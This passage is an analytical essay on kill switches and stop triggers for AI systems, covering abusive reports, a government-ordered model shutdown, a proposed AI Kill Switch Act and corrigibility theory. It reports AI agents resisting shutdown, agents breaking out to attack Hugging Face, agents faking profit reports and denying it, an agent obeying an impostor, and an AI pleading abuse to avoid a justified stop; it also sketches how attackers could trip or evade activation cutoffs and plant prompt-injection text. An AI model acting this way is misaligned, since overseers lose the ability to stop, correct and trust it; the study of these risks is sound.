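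Hiding a skill mainly keeps new users from finding it, and agents that already have it may well keep using it. OpenClaw lets moderators lift a hold after a false alarm, and according to its *API and trust*, owners can request a new scan if they think the registry wrongly flagged their skill. A scan should expose an invented accusation fairly well, but it would help less against a claim of impersonation, which depends on who the publisher is.

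OpenClaw warns that abusing the report function can lead to action against the reporter's account, but it describes no case of this. The rules seem to make the attack possible, but it has no documented example. A false complaint to an AI provider about a customer's account could do more damage, because closing the account would stop every agent that runs on it. It is unclear how much weight providers give to such complaints, so the risk is unclear too.

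### Cutoffs that count activations

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support requests and other internal work. Its AI agents start automatically when a record, such as a support ticket, meets a condition the company has set. A badly written condition can start an agent on the same ticket repeatedly, and the company pays each time. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* describes a cutoff for these repeated starts. By default, a ticket counts as a problem after five activations in 24 hours, and the cutoff responds when at least 25 tickets reach that number on the same day. If this continues for three consecutive days, the cutoff can disable the trigger that starts the agent.

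An outsider would therefore have to cause at least 375 activations (25 × 5 × 3). If a company's agent starts whenever a customer adds a message to a ticket, a short script could reach that number by opening 25 tickets and sending five messages a day on each for three days. It is unclear whether this would work against a real company. ServiceNow discusses faulty conditions, not hostile customers, and much depends on whether a company lets outsiders' messages start its agents.

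Several features limit the damage. The default setting only sends warnings, and a company has to choose the mode that disables anything. Even in that mode, the people responsible get emails on the first two days, so they can look at the tickets before the stop. Once they switch the trigger back on, the count restarts, so the attacker needs three more days to stop it again.

An attacker could use the same numbers to avoid the cutoff. Somebody who wanted to run up the company's bill could start the agent a thousand times a day on each of 24 tickets. Under the default settings, those 24,000 daily activations would not trigger a warning, while 125 activations spread evenly over 25 tickets would. Companies can change all of these thresholds.

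Other cutoffs respond to what an agent seems to be doing. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, OpenAI changed its procedures after its agents attacked Hugging Face. An AI monitor now reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI says the system would have alerted them more than a day before the breach. Stopping by default is sensible when the danger may be spreading, but someone who planted alarming text in an agent's path could force a pause if staff couldn't identify the false alarm in time. Axios reports no such attempt.

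The effect of such an attack would depend on how much the pause stops. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. An operator who can trace an alarm to a single poisoned document could halt only the request that read it and leave the company's other agents running.

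## Stopping an AI model by government order

The operator of an AI agent can choose how much to pause, but when a government orders a stop, officials set its scope and the company has to find a way to comply. In June 2026 the United States used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public was already using, which Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes as a first. The order led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

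### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers that blocked requests for help with hacking.

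Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 and found a jailbreak, a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

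At 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, officials phoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic kept them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* describes a copy seen by Bloomberg, in which Lutnick required a licence before any "foreign person" anywhere could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties. By about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

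American export rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even if that person is in California. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order took effect at once. Many people also reach a model through other companies' software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the duty to comply could extend to any internal tool or agent that sends data to the model. Anthropic could be sure of excluding every foreign national only by excluding everyone.

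### What the jailbreak proved

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the flaw narrow. The company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a report it believed was behind the order. In later tests, three less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same.

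These tests are the company's own, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions a system's defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed far out of proportion.

Officials saw the finding differently because of the model behind Fable 5's safeguards. One told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, so a bypass that would be minor in another model could be serious in this one. Administration officials also claimed that the workaround gave access to the underlying model's full hacking abilities, as Fox Business reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, but Anthropic's tests contradict this.

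The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the order, because the government had other worries about Mythos. According to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic later told them that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of gaining access, though it is unclear on what basis. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this with it.

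The parties also disagree about the warning. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he refused. A senior White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the first call gave no details, only the 90-minute demand, and that the company had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts come from participants, and both could be largely accurate. Officials wanted the model offline until Anthropic had dealt with the flaw, while Anthropic wanted to examine the claim with the model still running, which officials could easily have taken as a refusal.

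The main question is how much a narrow jailbreak reveals about whether a model is badly protected. Anthropic maintains that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak. If, to use invented figures, researchers can find one in every badly protected model and in 95% of well-protected ones, an official who had put the chance that Fable 5 was badly protected at 10% should raise it to only 10.5% after Amazon's report. A universal jailbreak, which unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, would be much stronger evidence. If researchers could find one in 60% of badly protected models and 5% of well-protected ones, the chance would rise from 10% to 57%. Anthropic says that nobody had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5.

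Weak evidence can justify a stop when the possible harm is very large. If an attack would cost $100 billion and stopping the model would cost $2 billion, the stop is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an attack by more than two percentage points. But if Anthropic is right that the flaw was narrow, the report gave little reason to think an attack was more likely. In that case, the government had almost as much reason to stop Fable 5 on 9 June, when it let the release go ahead, as it had on 12 June.

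None of the accounts shows that Amazon acted in bad faith. It told Anthropic before it told the government, and as a part-owner of Anthropic it stood to lose from any damage to the company. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all leading models. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Less is known about the five other companies, which the press accounts do not name. On present evidence this was a sincere complaint of disputed weight, so it does not count as an abusive report even if the stop was a mistake.

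Some critics suspected the officials' motives. Earlier in 2026, the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

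### The order as a stop trigger

The government issued the order without any formal complaint procedure. Any competent researcher might have found the jailbreak, but few could have described it to the Treasury secretary by phone. The need for such access keeps out strangers with throwaway email accounts. But well-connected complainants can speak to officials in private, and the target may not learn what they said. Anthropic had to infer the government's probable case from a report it had seen.

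No published standard set the threshold either. Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions, though he cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. A Harvard Law Review blog essay explains that he used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because the rules predate AI systems that people use over the internet. The Harvard essay says it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a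 prompt from abroad.

The scope grew in two steps. The reported flaw was in Fable 5's safeguards, but Lutnick's order also covered Mythos 5, perhaps because of the argument over who was using it. Then the limit on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone, much as a registrar with no narrower tool took down all of itch.io over one page. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls export controls blunt for this purpose because governments designed them for things that cross borders, while a model stays on American servers and only its answers cross the border. An order to block the reported technique, or to suspend the accounts using it, would have matched the flaw more closely.

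A web host has little reason to resist a copyright notice against someone else's page. Anthropic had a strong reason to resist because it had to stop its own newest products, but it still complied within five hours of receiving the letter. When penalties are this heavy, an intermediary's own interest in the target does little to protect it.

Lutnick's letter described how to apply for a licence, but Anthropic also negotiated the models' return, sending technical staff to Washington for talks that had no deadline. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for certain trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The version with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because its users were few and known to the government. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, saying that his department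 had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong hands (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after about 18 days. A page taken down under American copyright law can stay offline for about as long after a counter-notice, but its author knows the latest date for its return.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also committed to giving the government earlier access to powerful new models and notifying officials of significant jailbreaks. The settlement fits Anthropic's description better, because fixing a single technique makes more sense for a narrow flaw than for a general failure of the safeguards. Officials may have cared more about the commitments than the classifier, given their complaints about Anthropic's attitude.

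The new classifier blocks more harmless programming requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users also found the model refusing basic biology questions after its return. These refusals are very small false stops, and they continued after the government lifted the order.

Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others can find it. The first score is hard for a complainant to exaggerate, because anyone with the report can try the same task on other models. Amazon's finding would have scored low on this first measure if Anthropic's tests are right.

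### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would give the government a specific power to order AI models stopped. It would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, are offered to people outside the company, and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. The company would have to maintain the ability to cut off particular users, stop the model from answering anyone, or shut it down altogether.

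The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such action after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the government's cybersecurity agency and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could veto the order. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order and that the government would have no shutdown control of its own.

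A covered incident occurs when a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, or conceals an action, intention or capability from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism. Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. So does a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Incidents in "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count. Red-teaming means attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its weaknesses.

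The order has to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The Secretary could have the company suspend a misused account, but only a much graver incident would justify shutting down a model. The company would have to notify affected users where practicable, confirm that it had complied, and preserve the model's parameters and operating records. Without the parameters, it could not restore the model.

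The company could contest the order in two ways.

| Step | Deadline | Status of the order |
|---|---|---|
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | Remains in force |
| Secretary decides | 5 days after the request | Remains in force; silence counts as refusal |
| Company petitions the federal appeals court in Washington | 60 days after the order | No automatic suspension |

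The company has sixty days to petition the court, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The bill does not require the company to ask for reconsideration first, so it could petition on the first day. If it does ask the Secretary first, it may wait a week for an answer, and ignoring the request has the same effect as reviewing and refusing it.

Violating the Act could cost up to $2 million a day, and defying an emergency order up to $20 million a day, in both cases after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The smallest company the bill covers earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so it could hardly afford to defy an order. A model that earned more than $7.3 billion a year would bring in more than the maximum fine of $20 million a day, but the government could still ask the Attorney General to seek a court order against its owner.

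### Abuses the bill prevents and abuses it permits

The bill would make it harder for a rival to stop a model with a staged demonstration. Someone who jailbreaks a model in a structured test and sends the results to Washington has not shown a covered incident. On the facts reported so far, Amazon's finding would probably not have qualified either, because the researchers were testing the model and the reports describe no harm on the scale the bill requires. But the bill would not have prevented the June order, because it does not limit the export-control powers that Lutnick used. An official could still send a letter like his without showing a covered incident.

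Planted evidence would be easier to use. The bill sets no minimum harm for a loss-of-control scenario, and strangers can already change what agents do by leaving instructions on web pages. Suppose a saboteur hides text on a page that makes a company's agent delete a customer's files and leave the deletion out of its report. The agent has pursued a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, and the company's own records prove it. The response must be proportionate, which should limit it to something small, such as blocking the page. But the Secretary would decide what was proportionate, and the company would have to obey while it appealed.

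The Secretary could determine that an incident had occurred without meeting any particular standard of evidence or giving the company reasons. Every order would require a report to Congress describing the determination, but the bill sets no deadline for the report. An audit would check whether the company had obeyed the order, but not whether the incident had happened. A company that received an order as bare as Lutnick's letter would have 48 hours to request reconsideration, perhaps without knowing what it was accused of.

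The bill creates no channel for people who report incidents and adds no penalty for false reports, though general federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly to federal officials. It also has no procedure for confirming that an order is genuine, so a company facing penalties of $20 million a day might act on a forged order before checking it. Rules made under the Act could add a simple check, such as a signed message or a call to a known number.

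An emergency order would also have no expiry date. The Secretary would not have to review it after a month or lift it once the danger had passed, so a company that lost its appeal might have to negotiate to have the order lifted, as Anthropic did. Only the company could appeal, so a hospital that relied on a suspended model would have no way to challenge the order, although the stop might harm it more than the company. The Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the bill does not repeat this requirement for individual orders.

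The Secretary could also update by rule, every year, which companies and systems the Act covers. That would help the law keep up with the technology. It would also let an administration change the definitions to include a company it disliked, though the rule would have to consider several factors, including the burden on small businesses.

### Support, objections and progress in Congress

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office argued that no law requires developers to be able to shut down a powerful model that behaves dangerously. It described the June order as an awkward use of export law and cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a supporter of the bill, argued that Congress should act before a crisis forces it to. Lieu's office also cited an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86%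 of voters wanted a guaranteed shutdown capability. As described, the poll question was about what companies must be able to do, so the result is weak evidence about support for letting the Secretary order a shutdown.

Neither incident fits the bill's definitions well, although Lieu's office claimed that the bill addresses the problems behind both. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill concerns systems offered to outsiders and excludes structured testing. The sponsors could reply that agents that had broken out were no longer in the "controlled environment" that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires. That would deal with the testing exclusion, but the model would still be unreleased. Congress could fix the problem by covering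 any system that acts on outside computers without permission, wherever it started.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that the government probably could not use such a power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face case supports him, since OpenAI took days to recognise the agents as its own, and until then the Secretary could not have known which company to order. He thinks officials are more likely to misuse the power. He also warned that companies might treat the legal minimum as sufficient and stop competing on safety, and that American firms would bear costs that Chinese firms would not. The capability requirement seems unlikely to be the main cost, because Anthropic could already switch off two models in an evening. An order that kept a leading model offline for weeks would cost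 far more.

Thierer also raised the First Amendment, because an official who can shut down a communications technology can silence the people who use it. A 2010 proposal to give the government emergency control over the internet failed partly because of such fears. The bill's list of incidents doesn't include a model's opinions, so an official who wanted to suppress speech would have to present the order as a response to something else. A court could recognize the pretext, but perhaps only after an election.

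Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, in the legal publication Lawfare, that it remains dangerously unclear who would pull such triggers, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 names the person who decides, but it is less clear about what an order would shut off, because one system can run in thousands of other companies' products. Its definition of loss of control also leaves much of the justification to the Secretary.

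Without a statute, the government may still have the power to stop a model. Axios, in *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), described the choice as one between trusting companies with huge commercial incentives and accepting secretive decisions by governments. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, provided that a law sets out a transparent and fair process grounded in technical facts. The bill would add a defined trigger, a duty of proportionality and a route to a named court, all of which the June order lacked. It would come much closer to what Anthropic asked for if it also barred the use of export controls for domestic shutdowns, required written reasons and let each order lapse unless the Secretary renewed it.

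On 26 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new House, where Democrats will hold the majority.

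## Does the comparison with AI shutdown hold?

Most of the abuses described so far did not involve an AI system. Applying their lessons to one takes an argument by analogy, with three premises and a conclusion:

1. If many parties can stop a system, some of them will wish its owner or its users harm.
2. If complaints are cheap and the intermediary acts on them unchecked, some complaints will be abusive.
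3. False stops harm users, and they lead operators to ignore the trigger or remove it.
4. Therefore, a trigger that many parties can pull needs a cost to the complainant, a check, or a narrow effect.

### Testing the premises

The claim about hostile parties follows mostly from arithmetic. If each party has a 1% chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one is hostile is about 10% with ten parties and 63% with a hundred. Parties can be hostile without a financial motive. Passengers of the English rail company Greater Anglia deliberately set off 219 train alarms without cause in 2018, causing more than 4,100 minutes of delays, according to a company statement that Perez cites.

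Railways also show a limit to the claim about easy, unchecked complaints. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, required a driver who ran over a detonator (a small explosive charge clipped to the rail) to stop the train at once. Detonators were easy to lay, and nobody checked the reason first. But only staff such as guards, gatekeepers and signalmen carried them on duty, so the railway had already chosen who could give the warning. Choosing complainants in advance can therefore replace checking each complaint, but then not everyone can use the trigger.

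False stops clearly harm users, even on an escalator, but the evidence that they lead operators to neglect a trigger is weaker. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority at first did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because officials feared that pranksters would press them. It ordered prominent signs in 1989, after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. At a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, operators attributed several alarms to a familiar fault, and a gas release killed four workers. Washington acted on a fear of pranks, and nobody had set off the La Porte alarms maliciously, so neither case shows an operator neglecting a trigger because of abuse.

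Web hosts kept complying with copyright notices even though some were forged, because the people whose pages were removed bore most of the loss. Operators probably neglect a trigger only when false stops are expensive for them. An AI company loses revenue whenever its model is offline, so this condition fits AI companies better than web hosts.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but each remedy has drawbacks. Penalties rarely reach anonymous complainants, and a check can fail the people it is meant to serve. On current London Underground trains, an alarm pulled between stations alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. At Holland Park in 2013, smoke filled a carriage, and passengers pulled the alarm but saw no sign that anyone had noticed. About thirteen, including children, climbed out onto the track. In a similar incident at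 Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 passengers got themselves off a train. People who report a dangerous AI system and hear nothing may likewise try to stop it themselves.

### When a missed stop is much worse

An AI company that misses a justified stop might leave running a system that kills people, whereas a copyright host that misses a justified notice only leaves a pirated film online. If so, the company should perhaps accept many false stops, and the abuse of copyright notices would be a poor guide to designing stop triggers.

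A simple rule makes this objection precise. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, F the cost of a false stop and M the cost of a missed stop. Stopping has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because the stop is a mistake if the system is safe. Letting the system run has an expected cost of p × M. Stopping is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed stop and a false stop are equally harmful, the operator should stop the system when danger is more likely than not. If a missed stop is 1,000 times as harmful as a false one, the threshold falls to a 1 in 1,001 chance of danger, or about 0.1%. The operator should then stop the system even when it is 99% likely to be safe.

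The rule takes p as given, but when the evidence consists of reports, an adversary who can report at will affects both p and the number of stops. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system is dangerous on one day in 100,000. Honest users report it on 90% of dangerous days and, by mistake, on 0.1% of safe ones. With no abuse, a day with a report has a 0.89% chance of being dangerous. That is well above the threshold, so the operator should stop the system, and will stop it on a safe day about once every three years.

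The table shows what happens when somebody adds false reports on random days and the operator cannot tell them from honest ones.

| Days a year with an abusive report | Chance of danger on a day with a report | Better choice if M = 1,000 F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89% | Stop |
| 2 | 0.14% | Stop |
| 3 | 0.098% | Keep running |
| 365 | 0.001% | Keep running |

Three abusive reports a year are enough to make the trigger worthless. If the operator obeys daily reports, the system never runs, and the operator loses 365 F a year to avoid an expected loss of less than 4 F. If the operator ignores the reports, it also ignores the honest one on the day of real danger. Someone who wants a dangerous system to keep running can therefore use false reports too, by sending so many that the operator ignores them all, whereas copyright forgers have little reason to do this.

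This reply works only if the operator has no evidence besides the reports. A log that outsiders can't alter, or a reporter whose identity the operator has verified, would separate some honest reports from abusive ones, so a report could again indicate a higher chance of danger. The reply also fails if a missed stop is harmful enough. If M were a million times F, the threshold would be one in a million, which is below the one in 100,000 chance of danger on an ordinary day. The operator should then keep the system off every day, with or without a report. For a risk that large, the main decision is whether to run the system at all, and a complaint trigger matters much less.

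Making each stop shorter or narrower also helps. If this cut the harm from a false stop to a tenth, the threshold would fall to about 0.01%, and by the same calculation the operator could keep obeying the trigger with up to about 32 abusive reports a year. So the severe harm AI might do is a good reason for a sensitive trigger, but the operator can keep one only by checking reports or limiting what each report stops.

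### How common abuse is

The known cases of abuse are unrepresentative, because journalists and courts mostly hear from victims who fought back. Abusive reports may be a small share of all reports, as they were in YouTube's figures, although those figures count only the attempts that reviewers caught. There is even less evidence about AI systems, and much of it comes from researchers who set out to cause failures.

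The conclusion holds even if only a small share of reports are abusive, because a few can do great damage if each one stops a great deal. Suppose an AI provider receives 1,000 reports a year and 1% are abusive. If each report halts the whole service for a day, every customer loses ten days of service to the ten abusive reports. If each report pauses one task for an hour, the abusive reports stop ten hours of work in total.

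The share of reports that are abusive affects which remedy is worthwhile. If 10 of 1,000 reports are abusive and each check costs $20, checking them all costs $20,000, or $2,000 for each abusive report, even if the check catches every one. Checking is worthwhile only if a false stop costs more than $2,000. If only one report in 1,000 is abusive, the check costs $20,000 for each one caught, and making the stop narrower may be the better remedy. But the operator can't treat the past share as fixed, because a single attacker can raise it in an afternoon.

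Evidence about missed stops is selective as well. Perez's finding that nobody stopped the AI system in roughly 80% of incidents comes from the AI Incident Database, which collects cases where AI caused harm. The database is useful for finding missed stops but not for finding systems that someone halted without reason, so it can't show that false stops are rare.

### What a pause costs

Pausing software can do less damage than deleting an account. A banned Instagram creator loses income and followers' attention, while the operator of a paused AI model can load it again within minutes if nobody has deleted the file. Many users can switch to another product in the meantime. The F in the formula may then be small, which would justify a low threshold.

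Pausing a system costs more when more people depend on it. Suppose a fault would cause $1 million of damage if nobody stopped it. If a pause costs one customer $1,000, it is justified when the probability of a fault is above about 0.1%. If the pause costs 1,000 customers $1,000 each, the total cost is also $1 million and the threshold rises to 50%. A report that would justify halting one customer's agent could therefore be far too weak to justify halting the model that all the customers use, unless the danger also grows with the number of customers.

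In some settings, halting is itself dangerous. Perez describes a chemical plant, where an abrupt shutdown can cause the release it was meant to prevent, and the July 2013 train disaster at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. After a fire broke out in the locomotive of a parked oil train, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical systems, as railway instructions directed. That left no locomotive running to supply the air brakes, and the driver had applied too few hand brakes. The train rolled into the town and derailed, killing 47 people. Everyone had acted in good faith, but a saboteur who understood the brakes could have used the same instructions to cause the disaster deliberately.

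An AI agent that stops midway through a task can also leave behind instructions it has sent and jobs it has scheduled. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define that state.

A stop can also cause losses after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government ordered a six-month pause on deepwater drilling. A court blocked the order, and the government issued a second one to the same effect. Drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Customers who had built their business on an AI model might likewise leave after a long suspension and not return.

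### An AI system's own plea of abuse

A website owner can fairly argue that a complaint was malicious. An AI system could make the same argument to avoid a justified stop, and people would find it hard to tell whether the argument was honest.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) analyses why a system might act to avoid being stopped. It considers an agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected score. Suppose the agent expects a score of 100 if it keeps working, and its designers give it a score of c for shutting down when somebody presses a button. There is a 50% chance of a press, but the agent can give up 5 points to persuade people not to press, which cuts the chance to 10%.

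- If it does nothing, it expects 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × c.
- If it persuades them, it expects 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × c.

The agent gains from persuasion whenever c is below 88.75. The designers can't solve this by making c very large, because the agent would then try to get itself shut down. If it could give up 5 points to raise the chance of a press from 50% to 90%, it would gain by doing so whenever c was above 101.25. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might do harm on purpose so that its programmers press the button.

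Between those two values, neither kind of manipulation benefits the agent. But an AI system loses almost nothing by pleading abuse. If that loss falls from 5 points to zero, the safe range shrinks to a single value, 100, at which the agent is indifferent to being stopped. Any agent of this kind with even a slight preference for continuing would plead abuse whether or not the report was false, so its plea would not be evidence either way. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

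Critics doubt that real systems behave like this. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that an agent may have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and that these can outweigh any advantage in staying on. It also questions the best-known experiment, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for OpenAI's o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

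Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions. But Perez points out that Schlatter and colleagues also found most models more likely to resist when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to take priority, so clear wording helps but isn't a reliable safeguard.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different reason for a system to accept a stop. Its robot tries to benefit a person but is unsure how, and it treats a press of the switch as information. Suppose the robot estimates that an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. Waiting for the person, who will press the switch only if the action is harmful, has an expected value of 8, so the robot does better if it doesn't disable the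 switch.

False stops reduce that benefit. If saboteurs also block half of the good actions, waiting is worth only 4, the same as acting at once. If they block more than half, a robot that cares only about the expected result would have no reason to obey the switch and should bypass it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a press of the switch that is unrelated to the robot's conduct to a lightning strike. They also argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch.

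A system could also learn from experience to avoid or seek interruptions. Perez cites work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showing that repeated interruptions can teach this behavior unless the system's designers use a suitable algorithm.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants, which they acknowledge is a weakness. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the point. A system with other sources may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it can, and then decide. This describes an AI system that suspects a false report and investigates it while still running. If the report is true, the system will have stayed on through the danger.

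A system should therefore comply first and leave the appeal to people. By the threshold formula, if a missed stop does 1,000 times as much harm as a false one, a system that is 99% sure the report is abusive should still stop, because it would have to be more than 99.9% sure to justify continuing. Any fault that made it dangerous might also have made it overconfident.

People hearing an appeal against a shutdown shouldn't rely on the AI system's own records. Perez describes an experiment in which AI agents managing money, faced with dismissal, faked profit reports, overwrote the original data and denied doing so. The operator can appeal with logs stored outside the system, and a court or regulator can penalise the operator for lying. Users who have lost the service should be able to appeal too. The operator has a financial reason to call a report abusive, but so does a website owner, and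 the usual response is to require evidence.

An agent can comply first with stop requests without obeying everyone, because a stranger's demand is only a report for the operator to consider. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that obeyed an impostor. Twenty researchers spent two weeks testing AI agents that had email accounts, stored memories and access to Discord. One researcher changed his display name to match that of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where they had been talking, Ash noticed the trick because the account's user number had not changed. But when the researcher opened a new private channel, Ash accepted him as the owner, agreed to shut down, deleted the files that held its memory and instructions, and reassigned administrative access.

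Ash also gave in to a partly justified complaint. It had published the names of six researchers without their consent. One of them rejected each remedy it offered and demanded a larger one, until Ash agreed to leave the server and refused to answer other users. The complaint was true, but the resulting stop was disproportionate. When the owner intervened, Ash immediately agreed to stay.

An AI system that perfectly obeys the right people can still stop when it shouldn't. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves, for its formal model, that accepting human control and producing a net benefit for people are logically independent. For example, an operator deceived by a planted report can order a fully obedient hospital system to halt, and patients will suffer.

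### Complaints written by machines

People could abuse copyright takedowns, user reporting and bank freezes before AI could write a convincing letter. Now that it can, reviewers can no longer trust careful writing as a sign of honesty. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of honest complainants write a specific, coherent account and only 10% of dishonest ones do. An honest complainant is then eight times as likely as a dishonest one to send a detailed complaint. If free software raises the dishonest share to 80%, reviewers can no longer use detail to distinguish the two groups.

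Cheaper complaints also make smaller grudges worth pursuing. With a 30% chance of success and no penalty, an attack that costs $60 is worthwhile only if the result is worth more than $200 to the attacker, but if the cost falls to $1, the result only has to be worth more than $3.33.

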